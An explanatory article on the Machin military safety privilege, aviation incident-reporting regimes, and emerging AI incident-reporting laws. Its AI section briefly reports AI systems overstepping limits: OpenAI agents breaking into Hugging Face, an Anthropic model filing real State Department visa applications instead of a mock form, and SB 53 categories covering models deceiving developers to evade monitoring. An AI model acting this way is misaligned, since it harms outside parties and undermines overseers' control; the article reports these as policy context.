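# The US Military Safety Investigation Privilege and the Protection of AI Incident Reports

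## What did Machin v. Zuckert protect, and what can a litigant still obtain?

The military safety privilege is a rule of US evidence law that lets the armed forces keep part of an accident investigation out of civil lawsuits. It covers statements that witnesses gave to safety investigators in confidence and the investigators' own deliberations, but much of the factual evidence remains available to litigants. The rule dates from *Machin v. Zuckert*, a 1963 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lawyers often call it the Machin privilege. It is meant to encourage candor, because a pilot or mechanic who fears a lawsuit may hold back the detail that would prevent the next crash. But it can also deprive plaintiffs and defendants of evidence about a crash that has already happened. Company reports of AI failures involve a similar trade-off, though the comparison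 is an analogy because the privilege developed around military aircraft.

The privilege operates in discovery, the stage of a US civil lawsuit in which parties can compel others to hand over evidence. They can also subpoena outsiders, including a government department that has no part in the case. A party can usually obtain a document if it is relevant, but a privilege lets its holder withhold it.

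A safety report may carry any of five protections, and it can have one without the rest:

- A discovery privilege stops a litigant from obtaining the document.
- A public-records exemption stops members of the public from obtaining it by request. The main federal statute is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Its Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal documents that are normally privileged in litigation. An exemption does not by itself stop a litigant.
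- Inadmissibility keeps a document out of evidence even if both sides have read it.
- Immunity from penalties spares the person who reports some punishment, such as a fine or disciplinary action. It does not limit who may read the report.
- Removal of the reporter's identity takes out names and telling details, so that the rest can circulate.

### The crash and the missing evidence

On May 17, 1956, an Air Force B-25 bomber took off from Lowry Air Force Base in Denver. One of the pilots soon reported an overspeeding propeller, the crew tried to turn back, and the aircraft crashed. Jack Machin, the navigator, was the only survivor, and his injuries left him a paraplegic and an amputee. He sued United Aircraft Corporation, which had made the propeller assemblies. He remembered the right propeller overspeeding and then failing to feather (turn its blades edge-on to the airflow). The Air Force,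 which was not a party to the suit, held the evidence that might support his account.

Machin first tried to manage without the accident report. According to *In re Zuckert* (1961), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he obtained the names and addresses of fifteen witnesses and wrote to all of them. Three replied that they had seen the crash and nothing more, and a fourth referred him to an Air Force safety office. The other eleven did not reply, or his letters came back undelivered. He then subpoenaed the Secretary of the Air Force, Eugene Zuckert, for the report. Judge Matthews refused to quash the subpoena, finding that Machin's need outweighed the Secretary's objections. The judge also doubted that the Air Force could promise witnesses secrecy, since courts had already allowed discovery of such reports in suits where the United States was a party.

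The Secretary had not yet claimed any privilege. He did so a month later, a second judge quashed the subpoena, and Machin appealed.

The Air Force based its argument on its investigators' inability to compel testimony. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004) points out that civil crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses. In exchange for testimony, the military investigators promised to use it only for flight safety and not to reveal it outside the Air Force. Without that promise, the Inspector General warned, witnesses would say less and investigators would miss causes. He added that technical representatives from industry could not be expected to find their own company at fault if a plaintiff could later use the finding. This account of how people behave is plausible, but it is awkward in a suit against a manufacturer. The support for it came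 from the Air Force's own affidavits.

### Why a judge draws the line

Ten years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had decided *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which also concerned an Air Force accident report. A B-29 testing secret electronic equipment had crashed at Waycross, Georgia, in 1948, and the widows of three civilian observers sued the government. The Air Force refused to show the report even to the trial judge. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the circumstances showed a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. It added that once a court is satisfied that such secrets are at stake, no need for the evidence, however great, can overcome the claim of privilege. The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance of the aircraft and revealed no details of the secret equipment.

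Machin's case involved no secrets. A previous Secretary had already stated that the report contained no classified material. The D.C. Circuit therefore had to decide whether confidentiality could be worth protecting for the sake of the safety program alone, and it held that it could, especially where the government was not a party and had been cooperative. The court placed three things within the privilege:

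- testimony from private parties who took part in the investigation
- any conclusions based "in any fashion" on that testimony
- Air Force deliberations, and recommendations about policies to pursue.

The court did not extend the privilege to the factual findings of the Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage. Mechanics write such findings as part of their job, and the judges thought the prospect of litigation would not inhibit them.

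The Secretary responded by offering the mechanics' reports with every expression of "opinion, conjecture or speculation" removed. Two months later, the court rejected this reading as too narrow in a supplemental opinion. The privilege did not cover any conclusion by a mechanic that the propellers or their governors might be defective because of United Aircraft's negligence. A passage, even one stating an opinion, was privileged only if it drew on confidential testimony or policy deliberation.

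Someone had to read the reports to apply this test, and the appeals court would not let the Secretary apply it in his own case. *Reynolds* had excused the government from showing its report to a judge because even that might endanger military secrets. Here, a judge's reading could do no substantial harm. The appeals court therefore had the trial court review the mechanics' reports in camera, meaning that a judge would read them privately to decide which parts the government must disclose. The D.C. Circuit's *In Re Subpoena Served Upon Eugene M. Zuckert* (1964) allowed the trial judge to examine the entire file this way and gave the Air Force five days to object to any proposed disclosure.

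Machin never won the whole report from the appeals court. Over the course of the dispute, though, he obtained or could claim a good deal:

- a brief look at the report, without permission to copy it or take notes
- a summary of the board's findings, the witnesses' names and addresses, and written answers to questions he had put to the Secretary
- an offer to let him question witnesses under oath about anything relating to the cause of the crash, except classified matters
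- 34 photographs of the wrecked aircraft and its parts
- whatever portions of the mechanics' reports the trial judge found to be unprivileged.

The government offered Machin the witnesses only after the appeals judges noticed that it had made the same offer to the *Reynolds* widows and asked why Machin had not received it. The Air Force also agreed that the witnesses could refresh their memories from their earlier statements. Such testimony is probably the most useful thing a litigant can still obtain. The privilege protects what a witness told the safety board, but the witness can still testify about the accident itself, though perhaps less frankly than before the board.

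### Two investigations of one accident

The armed forces make the privilege workable by investigating serious accidents twice. A safety investigation serves only to prevent further accidents. A legal, or collateral, investigation gathers evidence for claims, discipline and public release. In the Air Force system of the 1970s and 1980s, witnesses before the legal board testified under oath, and the record was public. Witnesses before the safety board gave unsworn statements under a promise of confidentiality.

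In its Supreme Court brief, *United States of America v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (Department of Justice, 1983), the government explained that the safety board gave the legal board factual information and the names of witnesses, and withheld only what witnesses had told it in confidence. At oral argument, the Court heard that the Air Force released the factual part of the safety report on request but withheld the other part, which contained confidential statements, findings, analysis and recommendations.

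Congress protects the legal investigation of aircraft accidents differently. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, enacted in 1992, requires the final report to give the investigators' opinion on the cause if the evidence allows one. The public can read that opinion, but no one may use it as evidence in a civil or criminal proceeding arising from the accident. The statute expressly excludes safety investigations.

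The current rules for safety investigations come from Department of Defense Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), amended in June 2019. A government listing, Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, still shows the 2011 text as the one in effect. Under the instruction, an investigator must make any promise of confidentiality explicitly, document it, and give it only where a witness's cooperation requires it. The instruction forbids blanket promises to all witnesses. A promise covers only what the witness tells the safety investigator, so if the witness repeats the same facts to the legal board, that second statement is not protected.

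These rules combine several of the five protections. The department bars any use of privileged safety information to support discipline, or to determine liability for or against the government. This protects a witness from the consequences of a particular statement but does not grant general immunity. The legal board can establish the same misconduct from other evidence, and safety investigators who discover criminal conduct that caused the accident must suspend their work and notify the criminal investigators. The department's safety centers may also "sanitize" a report by removing the date, place, names, confidential statements and anything else that identifies the accident. The remaining findings and recommendations then lose their privileged status. This may be impossible for an accident that drew wide publicity, in which case the report stays closed.

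The department claims more protection for opinions about causes than the D.C. Circuit gave it in 1963. Its list of privileged material includes safety investigators' opinions, analyses and conclusions about causes, whether or not they draw on a confidential statement. The court had said that the privilege would not cover any opinions in mechanics' reports about a defective propeller as a possible cause. One can reconcile the two positions by treating mechanics as providing evidence and board members as deliberating, but courts have not agreed on how far an opinion about causes counts as deliberation.

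### Closing the route through public records

The privilege would protect little if a litigant could get the same statements through a public-records request. Two manufacturers tried this after Captain Richard Hoover sued them over his ejection equipment. The engine of his F-106B had failed in flight in October 1973, and he was severely injured when he ejected. The Air Force gave the manufacturers the full legal investigation and factual parts of the safety investigation. It withheld the unsworn statements of Hoover and of the airman who had rigged his parachute equipment, so the privilege kept the defendants from seeing what the man suing them had told investigators.

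In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 protected both statements. The exemption covers internal agency documents that a party suing the agency could not normally obtain, and the Machin privilege normally kept such statements out of discovery. The Court thought it would be anomalous if litigants could use FOIA to supplement civil discovery. It also reasoned that the public loses little, because the government would not have obtained the information without promising confidentiality. That reasoning depends on the Air Force's claim about candor, and the evidence for that claim was again an affidavit from the official in charge of the program.

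*Weber* is narrower than later citations can suggest. It settles how Exemption 5 treats the privilege, but not whether the privilege is sound. The companies had conceded that the privilege covered the statements, except to argue that no one had promised confidentiality, a claim the record contradicted. In footnote 14 the Court therefore assumed "without deciding" that the material was privileged, and declined to consider arguments from outside parties that no privilege applied. By then Congress had failed several times to act on bills that would have written the privilege into statute, so it remained judge-made law.

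Footnote 13 leaves open whether civilians' statements to the Air Force are "intra-agency" documents, because both witnesses in that case were Air Force personnel. Machin's definition of the discovery privilege referred specifically to private parties, so a contractor's statement could in principle be protected from a litigant's subpoena but still be open to a FOIA request.

### Can a litigant's need overcome the privilege?

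The Supreme Court told the manufacturers to argue any special need for the statements in Hoover's lawsuit, and acknowledged that showing such a need may occasionally justify discovery. *Lofgren v. Polaris Industries Inc* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, shows how hard that is in practice.

Christopher Lofgren, a West Point cadet, was injured while driving a Polaris MRZR vehicle in an Army training exercise at Fort Campbell, and he sued Polaris. The Army, which was not a party, produced its legal investigation in full and its safety investigation with redactions. Polaris sought the redacted material. It did not dispute that the privilege applied, but argued that its need for the material outweighed the Army's interest in withholding it. Judge Eli Richardson weighed five factors taken from cases on the related privilege for government deliberations.

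| Factor | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the information | The Army did not dispute it, but relevance alone does not overcome the privilege |
| Availability of other evidence | Polaris had access to the vehicle, the site, numerous Army witnesses and the whole legal report |
| Seriousness of the litigation | Nobody disputed it |
| Role of the government | The Army owned the vehicle and had a part in its design and testing, but was not a party |
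| Risk of making government employees timid in future | A significant factor against disclosure |

Polaris mainly argued that it was unfair for the jury to see one Army report and not the other. It knew what the redacted passages contained because it had received an unredacted draft, apparently without authorization. The judge would not let a leak that violated the privilege also defeat it. He also observed that the picture is incomplete whenever the Army releases one report and withholds part of the other, so accepting Polaris's argument would destroy the privilege.

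The judge did read the unredacted report in camera, and he upheld every redaction except for all or part of three sentences. In two places the Army had released the first half of a factual sentence about the vehicle cresting a berm and redacted the second half. In the third it had redacted an investigator's plain physical observation. None of these passages was privileged. The judge also warned Lofgren that he might exclude some or all of the legal report's text from the trial, since Polaris could not use the safety report to rebut it. A litigant who fails to obtain a privileged report may still be able to limit the other side's use of the public one.

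The judge noted that Polaris had not cited any case in which a party's need had overcome the military safety privilege. Judge Matthews put Machin's need first in 1961, but the Secretary had not yet claimed a privilege, so her decision is not an example. Neither are the rulings against the government that she relied on, which were even older.

A more recent candidate is *Mocaby v. USA et al*, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois decided in November 2021. Lewis Mocaby was injured when a pipe assembly fell on him on a barge during construction work at the Olmsted Dam. He sued the United States and the Army Corps of Engineers, among others, so this time the government was a defendant. Magistrate Judge Gilbert Sison ordered the release of many redacted passages from the Army's investigation, including summaries of witness interviews. He found that the safety investigation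 privilege did not apply because the investigators had promised no one confidentiality, the accident involved no aircraft, and the passages contained no deliberations or policy recommendations. For eight other pages, he upheld the separate deliberative process privilege, which protects the advice and opinions that go into government decisions.

The two judges also disagreed about the burden of persuasion and the scope of the privilege. In *Mocaby* the government had to show that its interest in confidentiality outweighed the plaintiff's need, whereas in *Lofgren* the burden in effect fell on the manufacturer. The *Lofgren* judge applied the privilege to a ground vehicle without hesitation, while the *Mocaby* judge read *Machin* as strongly implying that the privilege is limited to military aircraft. Both are trial-court rulings and do not bind other courts. The Department of Defense takes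 the broader view, authorizing promises of confidentiality in investigations of aviation accidents, friendly fire, and accidents involving complex or military-unique systems.

Criminal trials are a partial exception. If a judge reviews the privileged material in camera and orders limited disclosure because due process for the accused requires it, the department's rules allow the responsible Secretary to consider releasing the material for use in the trial.

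### Outside accident investigations

Courts have also disagreed about extending the privilege beyond accidents. In *Ahearn v. U.S. Army Materials & Mechanics Research Center* (1984), a man used FOIA to seek testimony that witnesses had given to the Army's Inspector General. Weeks after *Weber*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts ruled that Exemption 5 protected the confidential statements "for the same reasons" the Supreme Court had given for air crash investigations. In an opinion a few paragraphs long, the judge did not discuss whether an Inspector General's inquiry depends on promises to witnesses in the way that a crash investigation does.

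In *Kilroy v. N.L.R.B.* (1985), a barge company and its lawyer sought information from the National Labor Relations Board, a civilian agency. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio described the rule in *Machin* as "a narrow discovery privilege". On that description, an agency outside the military could not claim the same protection just because it had promised confidentiality. Under *Ahearn*'s reasoning, the promise is what matters, so the privilege would apply more widely, though the court in that case only had to extend it from one part of the military to another.

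## How does civil aviation protect safety reports, and does protection produce candor?

US civil aviation protects safety information through several arrangements rather than a single privilege like the military's. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents largely in public, and Congress limits how litigants may use the board's conclusions. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, waives some penalties for people who file these reports.

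### The NTSB publishes its findings but keeps them out of court

Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used" in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, but anyone can read the report.

Taken literally, "no part" would also exclude the investigators' measurements and observations. The Board's regulations avoid this by distinguishing two documents. According to *§ 835.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the bar applies to the "Board accident report", which contains the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. The "factual accident report" contains the results of the investigator's work, and the Board does not object to its use in court. A newsletter from the law firm Alan Armstrong Law contrasts this regulation with the "explicit, unambiguous" words of the statute. The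 line between facts and conclusions resembles the one in *Machin*, but there a judge had to find it by reading the file, whereas the NTSB puts the two kinds of material in separate documents.

Testimony by the Board's employees follows the same division. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), investigators may describe what they learned firsthand if litigants cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. They may not give opinions, so litigants who want an expert opinion on the cause must hire their own expert. In civil suits, investigators testify by deposition or in writing, not in court. They also need advance approval from the Board's general counsel, a requirement that still appears in FindLaw's *Scope of permissible testimony* (2025).

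Under the regulation, the purpose of these limits is to preserve the Board's impartiality, save its employees' time, and keep its views from unduly influencing lawsuits. These reasons have little to do with candor. The Board can subpoena witnesses, so it does not need to promise them secrecy as the Air Force did.

Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The Board may not release the audio to the public, though it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. A judge may let a litigant obtain the recording only after reviewing it in camera and finding that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must limit its use to that case and seal any part that becomes evidence. Congress specified by statute when a litigant's need overrides the protection, whereas judges applying the military privilege have had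 to weigh need case by case.

Most of the remaining record is open. The U.S. Code's *National Transportation Safety Board* chapter requires the Board to release the records it receives to anyone who asks, subject to the FOIA exemptions and a few others, such as one for trade secrets. The Board must therefore release witness statements by default, whereas a military safety board would withhold them if it had promised confidentiality. One exception is meant to protect candor by requiring the Board to withhold safety information that someone volunteered outside an accident investigation if the Board finds that disclosure would discourage such volunteering.

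### How ASRS works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash that a warning about an earlier near miss might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning everyone else.

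The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 but did not want to receive the reports itself. It recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. NASA does not police pilots, so it became the neutral recipient, and ASRS opened in April 1976. The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the processing:

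1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant, drone operator or anyone else files a report online or on paper. Airlines can also forward copies of reports that their employees have filed internally.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the NTSB and the FAA. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. In both cases the reporter's identity stays attached.
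3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert the organization able to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, with a time stamp as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove any other identifying details, add selected reports to a public database, and destroy the originals.

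The FAA makes reporters two separate promises. It will not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller. For that situation it offers a safe harbor, which is a promise of reduced or no legal liability for people who meet stated conditions. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if:

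- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

According to the FAA's circular, the FAA grants the enforcement waiver and NASA receives the reports. A footnote in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, mistakenly attributes this immunity to the NTSB.

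The circular does not explain why the program excludes accidents and crimes, but the reasons are easy to infer. The NTSB already investigates accidents and can compel evidence. Letting pilots escape punishment for a crash by filing a form would also discredit the program. The Global Aviation Information Network (GAIN), an industry and government group, argued in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) that employees would not find a blanket amnesty credible.

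The circular contains no promise about private lawsuits. A litigant would get little from NASA, though, because NASA does not keep the reporter's name or the original report. While it still has identifying information, NASA relies on FOIA Exemptions 5 and 6 (Exemption 6 protects personal privacy) to refuse public requests. An airline that forwards a report still has its own version after NASA destroys its copy. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, its 2025 request to continue the program, projects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100. In about 85 percent of cases, then, the reporter has already told an employer.

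| System | Who or what it protects | Against whom | What stays public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military safety privilege | Witnesses promised confidentiality, and investigators' deliberations | Litigants, FOIA requesters and military disciplinary authorities | The legal investigation and factual parts of the safety report |
| NTSB rules | The Board's independence, and the privacy of recorded crews | Parties to damages suits and, for recordings, the public | Most records, including the Board's conclusions and relevant parts of cockpit transcripts |
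| ASRS | Reporters and the people they name | The FAA, and anyone trying to identify them | Selected reports and alerts, without identifying details |

### What happened when Denmark changed its law

The courts that upheld the military privilege had affidavits from officials about candor but no measurements of it. Some numbers are available from Denmark, from before and after a change in the law.

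Until 2001, Danish authorities could not protect a report from release to the press or its author from prosecution. Fear of punishment kept air traffic controllers from reporting when aircraft came too close together. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on national television, and a parliamentary committee took it up. Denmark described the resulting system to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). From August 2001, the law required aviation professionals to report safety occurrences and prohibited both disclosure of the reports by the authorities and prosecution based on them.

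SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, describes Denmark's rules. A reporter gets immunity by filing within 72 hours, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report can be fined, and anyone who breaches confidentiality can be punished. If a report reveals a problem with a controller's competence, the employer may still retrain them or remove them from duty, but not as a penalty. Staying silent is also risky for a controller, because the law obliges a pilot to report a controller's mistake, and the controller is then protected only if they have reported it too.

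An official of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, told GAIN that controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Denmark's own figures are roughly consistent with this. Of the 3,617 reports it received in 2002, about 24 percent, or some 870, concerned air traffic. Reports of flight occurrences, which pilots had already been filing under the old system, increased by more than 75 percent.

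These figures are good evidence that the reform as a whole worked, but they do not isolate the effect of confidentiality. Reporting became compulsory when it became confidential and safe from punishment. The regulator also issued new lists of events that each profession had to report, and Naviair's management wrote to every controller to explain the system. Some of the 900 reports concerned small deviations or technical malfunctions that controllers might never have thought to report before. Pilots already had a habit of reporting, so the increase in their reports may be a better guide to the reform's effect, but they too had a new legal duty to report.

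The number of reports also doesn't show how frank they are. A controller could file on time to avoid a fine and still leave out the most embarrassing detail, which is what the military privilege is supposed to draw out. The fears that led to the Danish law were mainly of prosecution, discipline and publicity, but a witness in a suit like Machin's might face no penalty at all. The Danish experience therefore supports protecting reporters from punishment more directly than it supports withholding their statements from injured people.

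ASRS figures are even harder to interpret. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and AIN (2025), an aviation news service, put the 2025 average at 11,000. Confidentiality and freedom from punishment may explain why people report at all, but they do not explain the growth, because NASA has kept both principles since it built the system on them in 1976. Electronic filing and forwarding by airlines probably account for much of the increase. The amount of flying also matters. Intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

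NASA predicts that removing the protections would cause "a significant loss of safety data". NASA knows its reporters well, but it is predicting the effect on a program it runs, as the Air Force did in its affidavits.

### Europe's "just culture" rules

Europe has extended a similar bargain across its aviation industry under the name "just culture". *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), guidance from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, defines this as a culture that does not punish people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. EUROCONTROL's task force had concluded that fines, license suspensions and hostile press coverage were reducing the number of incident reports. It was most concerned about the courts, because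 many legislators did not understand the need for a just culture.

The same guidance quotes the international standard for accident investigations then in force. It barred states from releasing witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation unless their judicial authorities decided that the need for disclosure outweighed the harm to future investigations. The justification was again that people might stop speaking openly to investigators. The standard is closer to the military privilege than the NTSB's rules are, because it protects the statements themselves and lets a legal authority weigh the need for them.

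EU Regulation 376/2014 later made just culture a legal requirement for reporting. The *Just Culture Toolbox* from ATCEUC, a European federation of controllers' unions, identifies Article 16 as the binding basis. A legal guarantee may not be enough if the people it covers do not understand it. For a student thesis at Lund University, Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains from European airlines, too few to show how common the problem is. The captains generally liked the idea of just culture, but Bjørn and Grønlykke concluded that it had not yet achieved its potential for reporting and urged airlines to teach pilots more about it.

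### More reports are not the same as fewer accidents

An increase in reports can mean that people are more willing to speak, that more is going wrong, or that more aircraft are flying. A decrease is also ambiguous. When reports to a program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell during 2025, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but cautioned that employees might be participating less. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating ASRS reports as a statistically valid sample. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online* page.

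Denmark's paper to ICAO measured success by the number of reports and gave no accident figures. Aviation accidents in a small country are probably too rare for two years of data to show much anyway. NASA has run ASRS for 50 years and calls the number of accidents the program has prevented "unknowable".

There is better evidence for an intermediate step, in which a report leads someone to fix a hazard. Danish reports revealed many potential runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle is wrongly on a runway, and the authorities and service providers took action. By April 2026, NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts based on ASRS reports. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions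 for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them.

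## What protection do AI incident reports have, and what has been proposed?

Laws in California and the European Union require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report some serious failures to the authorities. New York and Illinois will also require reports starting in January 2027. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, but a person suing the developer can still seek them in discovery. Federal officials have also demanded reports and discussed regulatory relief for some companies that come forward.

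Much of what the public knows about AI failures did not come from mandatory reports. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its intended limits. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of such breakouts, often weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Fear of lawsuits may explain part of the delay, but so may embarrassment or the time an investigation takes.

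### California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that the state trusts developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain the power to check. Incident reports are part of that evidence. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

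- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

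A risk is "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of these duties therefore begin only after someone has been hurt, and only the deception category clearly covers near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research organization, gives an example of an incident that was left out. California officials said the law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

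SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, along with the summaries that large developers must file about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Office of Emergency Services may still pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary each year. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law contains no safe harbor, so a developer that reports promptly is still liable for the incident itself.

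The law also bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a serious danger to the public. Like the military privilege, this encourages individuals to speak, but it protects them only from their employer. A plaintiff's lawyer could still question an employee under oath about what they saw and what they told the state.

### Why a public-records exemption does not stop a litigant

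If a model's failure injures someone and they sue the developer, they can demand the developer's copy of the incident report in discovery, along with drafts, system logs and internal messages, so they do not need the state's copy. The Public Records Act does not affect that demand because it governs access to the records of public bodies.

The act also does not settle whether litigants can obtain the state's copy. It expressly preserves their rights under California's discovery laws. The state could claim a separate privilege for information that public employees acquire in confidence. Unless another statute forbids the disclosure, a judge would then weigh the need for confidentiality against the need for the evidence, much as judges do with the military privilege. But this privilege belongs to the public body and gives the developer no right to withhold its own files.

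The Supreme Court's decision in *Weber* does not change this. The Court held that the witness statements were exempt from FOIA because litigants could not normally obtain them in discovery. But when a legislature exempts a document from public requests, that does not by itself prevent litigants from obtaining it.

A developer can still rely on the ordinary privileges for legal advice and for documents prepared because of expected litigation, but these fit incident reports poorly. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a data breach report to customers who were suing it. The security firm Mandiant had written the report under the direction of the bank's lawyers, but the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. A developer that files a report because a statute requires it would probably have more trouble than Capital One showing that it prepared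 the report because of expected litigation.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both apply from January 2027. New York gives developers less time to report than California does. A developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

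The shorter deadline makes protection more urgent, because three days after an incident engineers may have only guesses about what went wrong. A warning to regulators is most useful if it includes those guesses, but a plaintiff could later quote them as admissions. To prevent this, a state would have to explicitly bar discovery of the report or its use in evidence, since a promise that officials will keep it confidential would not be enough. Even an explicit state privilege would have limits, because federal courts in civil cases generally apply state privilege law only to claims that state law governs.

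The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the act's category for the most capable ones, must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice turns this phrase into deadlines, which run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

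| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The EU rules applied to at least one incident that California's did not. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But the EU does not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

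The AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets. This duty binds officials but does not entitle a developer to refuse a court order. European courts have traditionally offered litigants less discovery than American ones, but a new Product Liability Directive narrows the gap for software, including AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Once an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets.

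### The federal government demands reports

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report safety incidents, but the White House began demanding reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had acted outside its instructions during testing. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to complete a mock government form, but when the form did not load, it found the real one on the State Department's website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself.

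The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force considered disclosure a national security obligation. The task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. At the meeting, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was put in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.

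On October 16, three federal bodies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in the training of advanced AI: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, and the government's standards institute, NIST. Such guidance may improve what developers record and how quickly they react, but it cannot create a discovery privilege, which requires a statute, a court rule or a judge's decision. A company that follows the practices carefully may produce more written evidence that a future plaintiff could use against it.

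### The November offer of regulatory relief

Reuters reported that the task force discussed two separate matters at a meeting on November 12: national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences".

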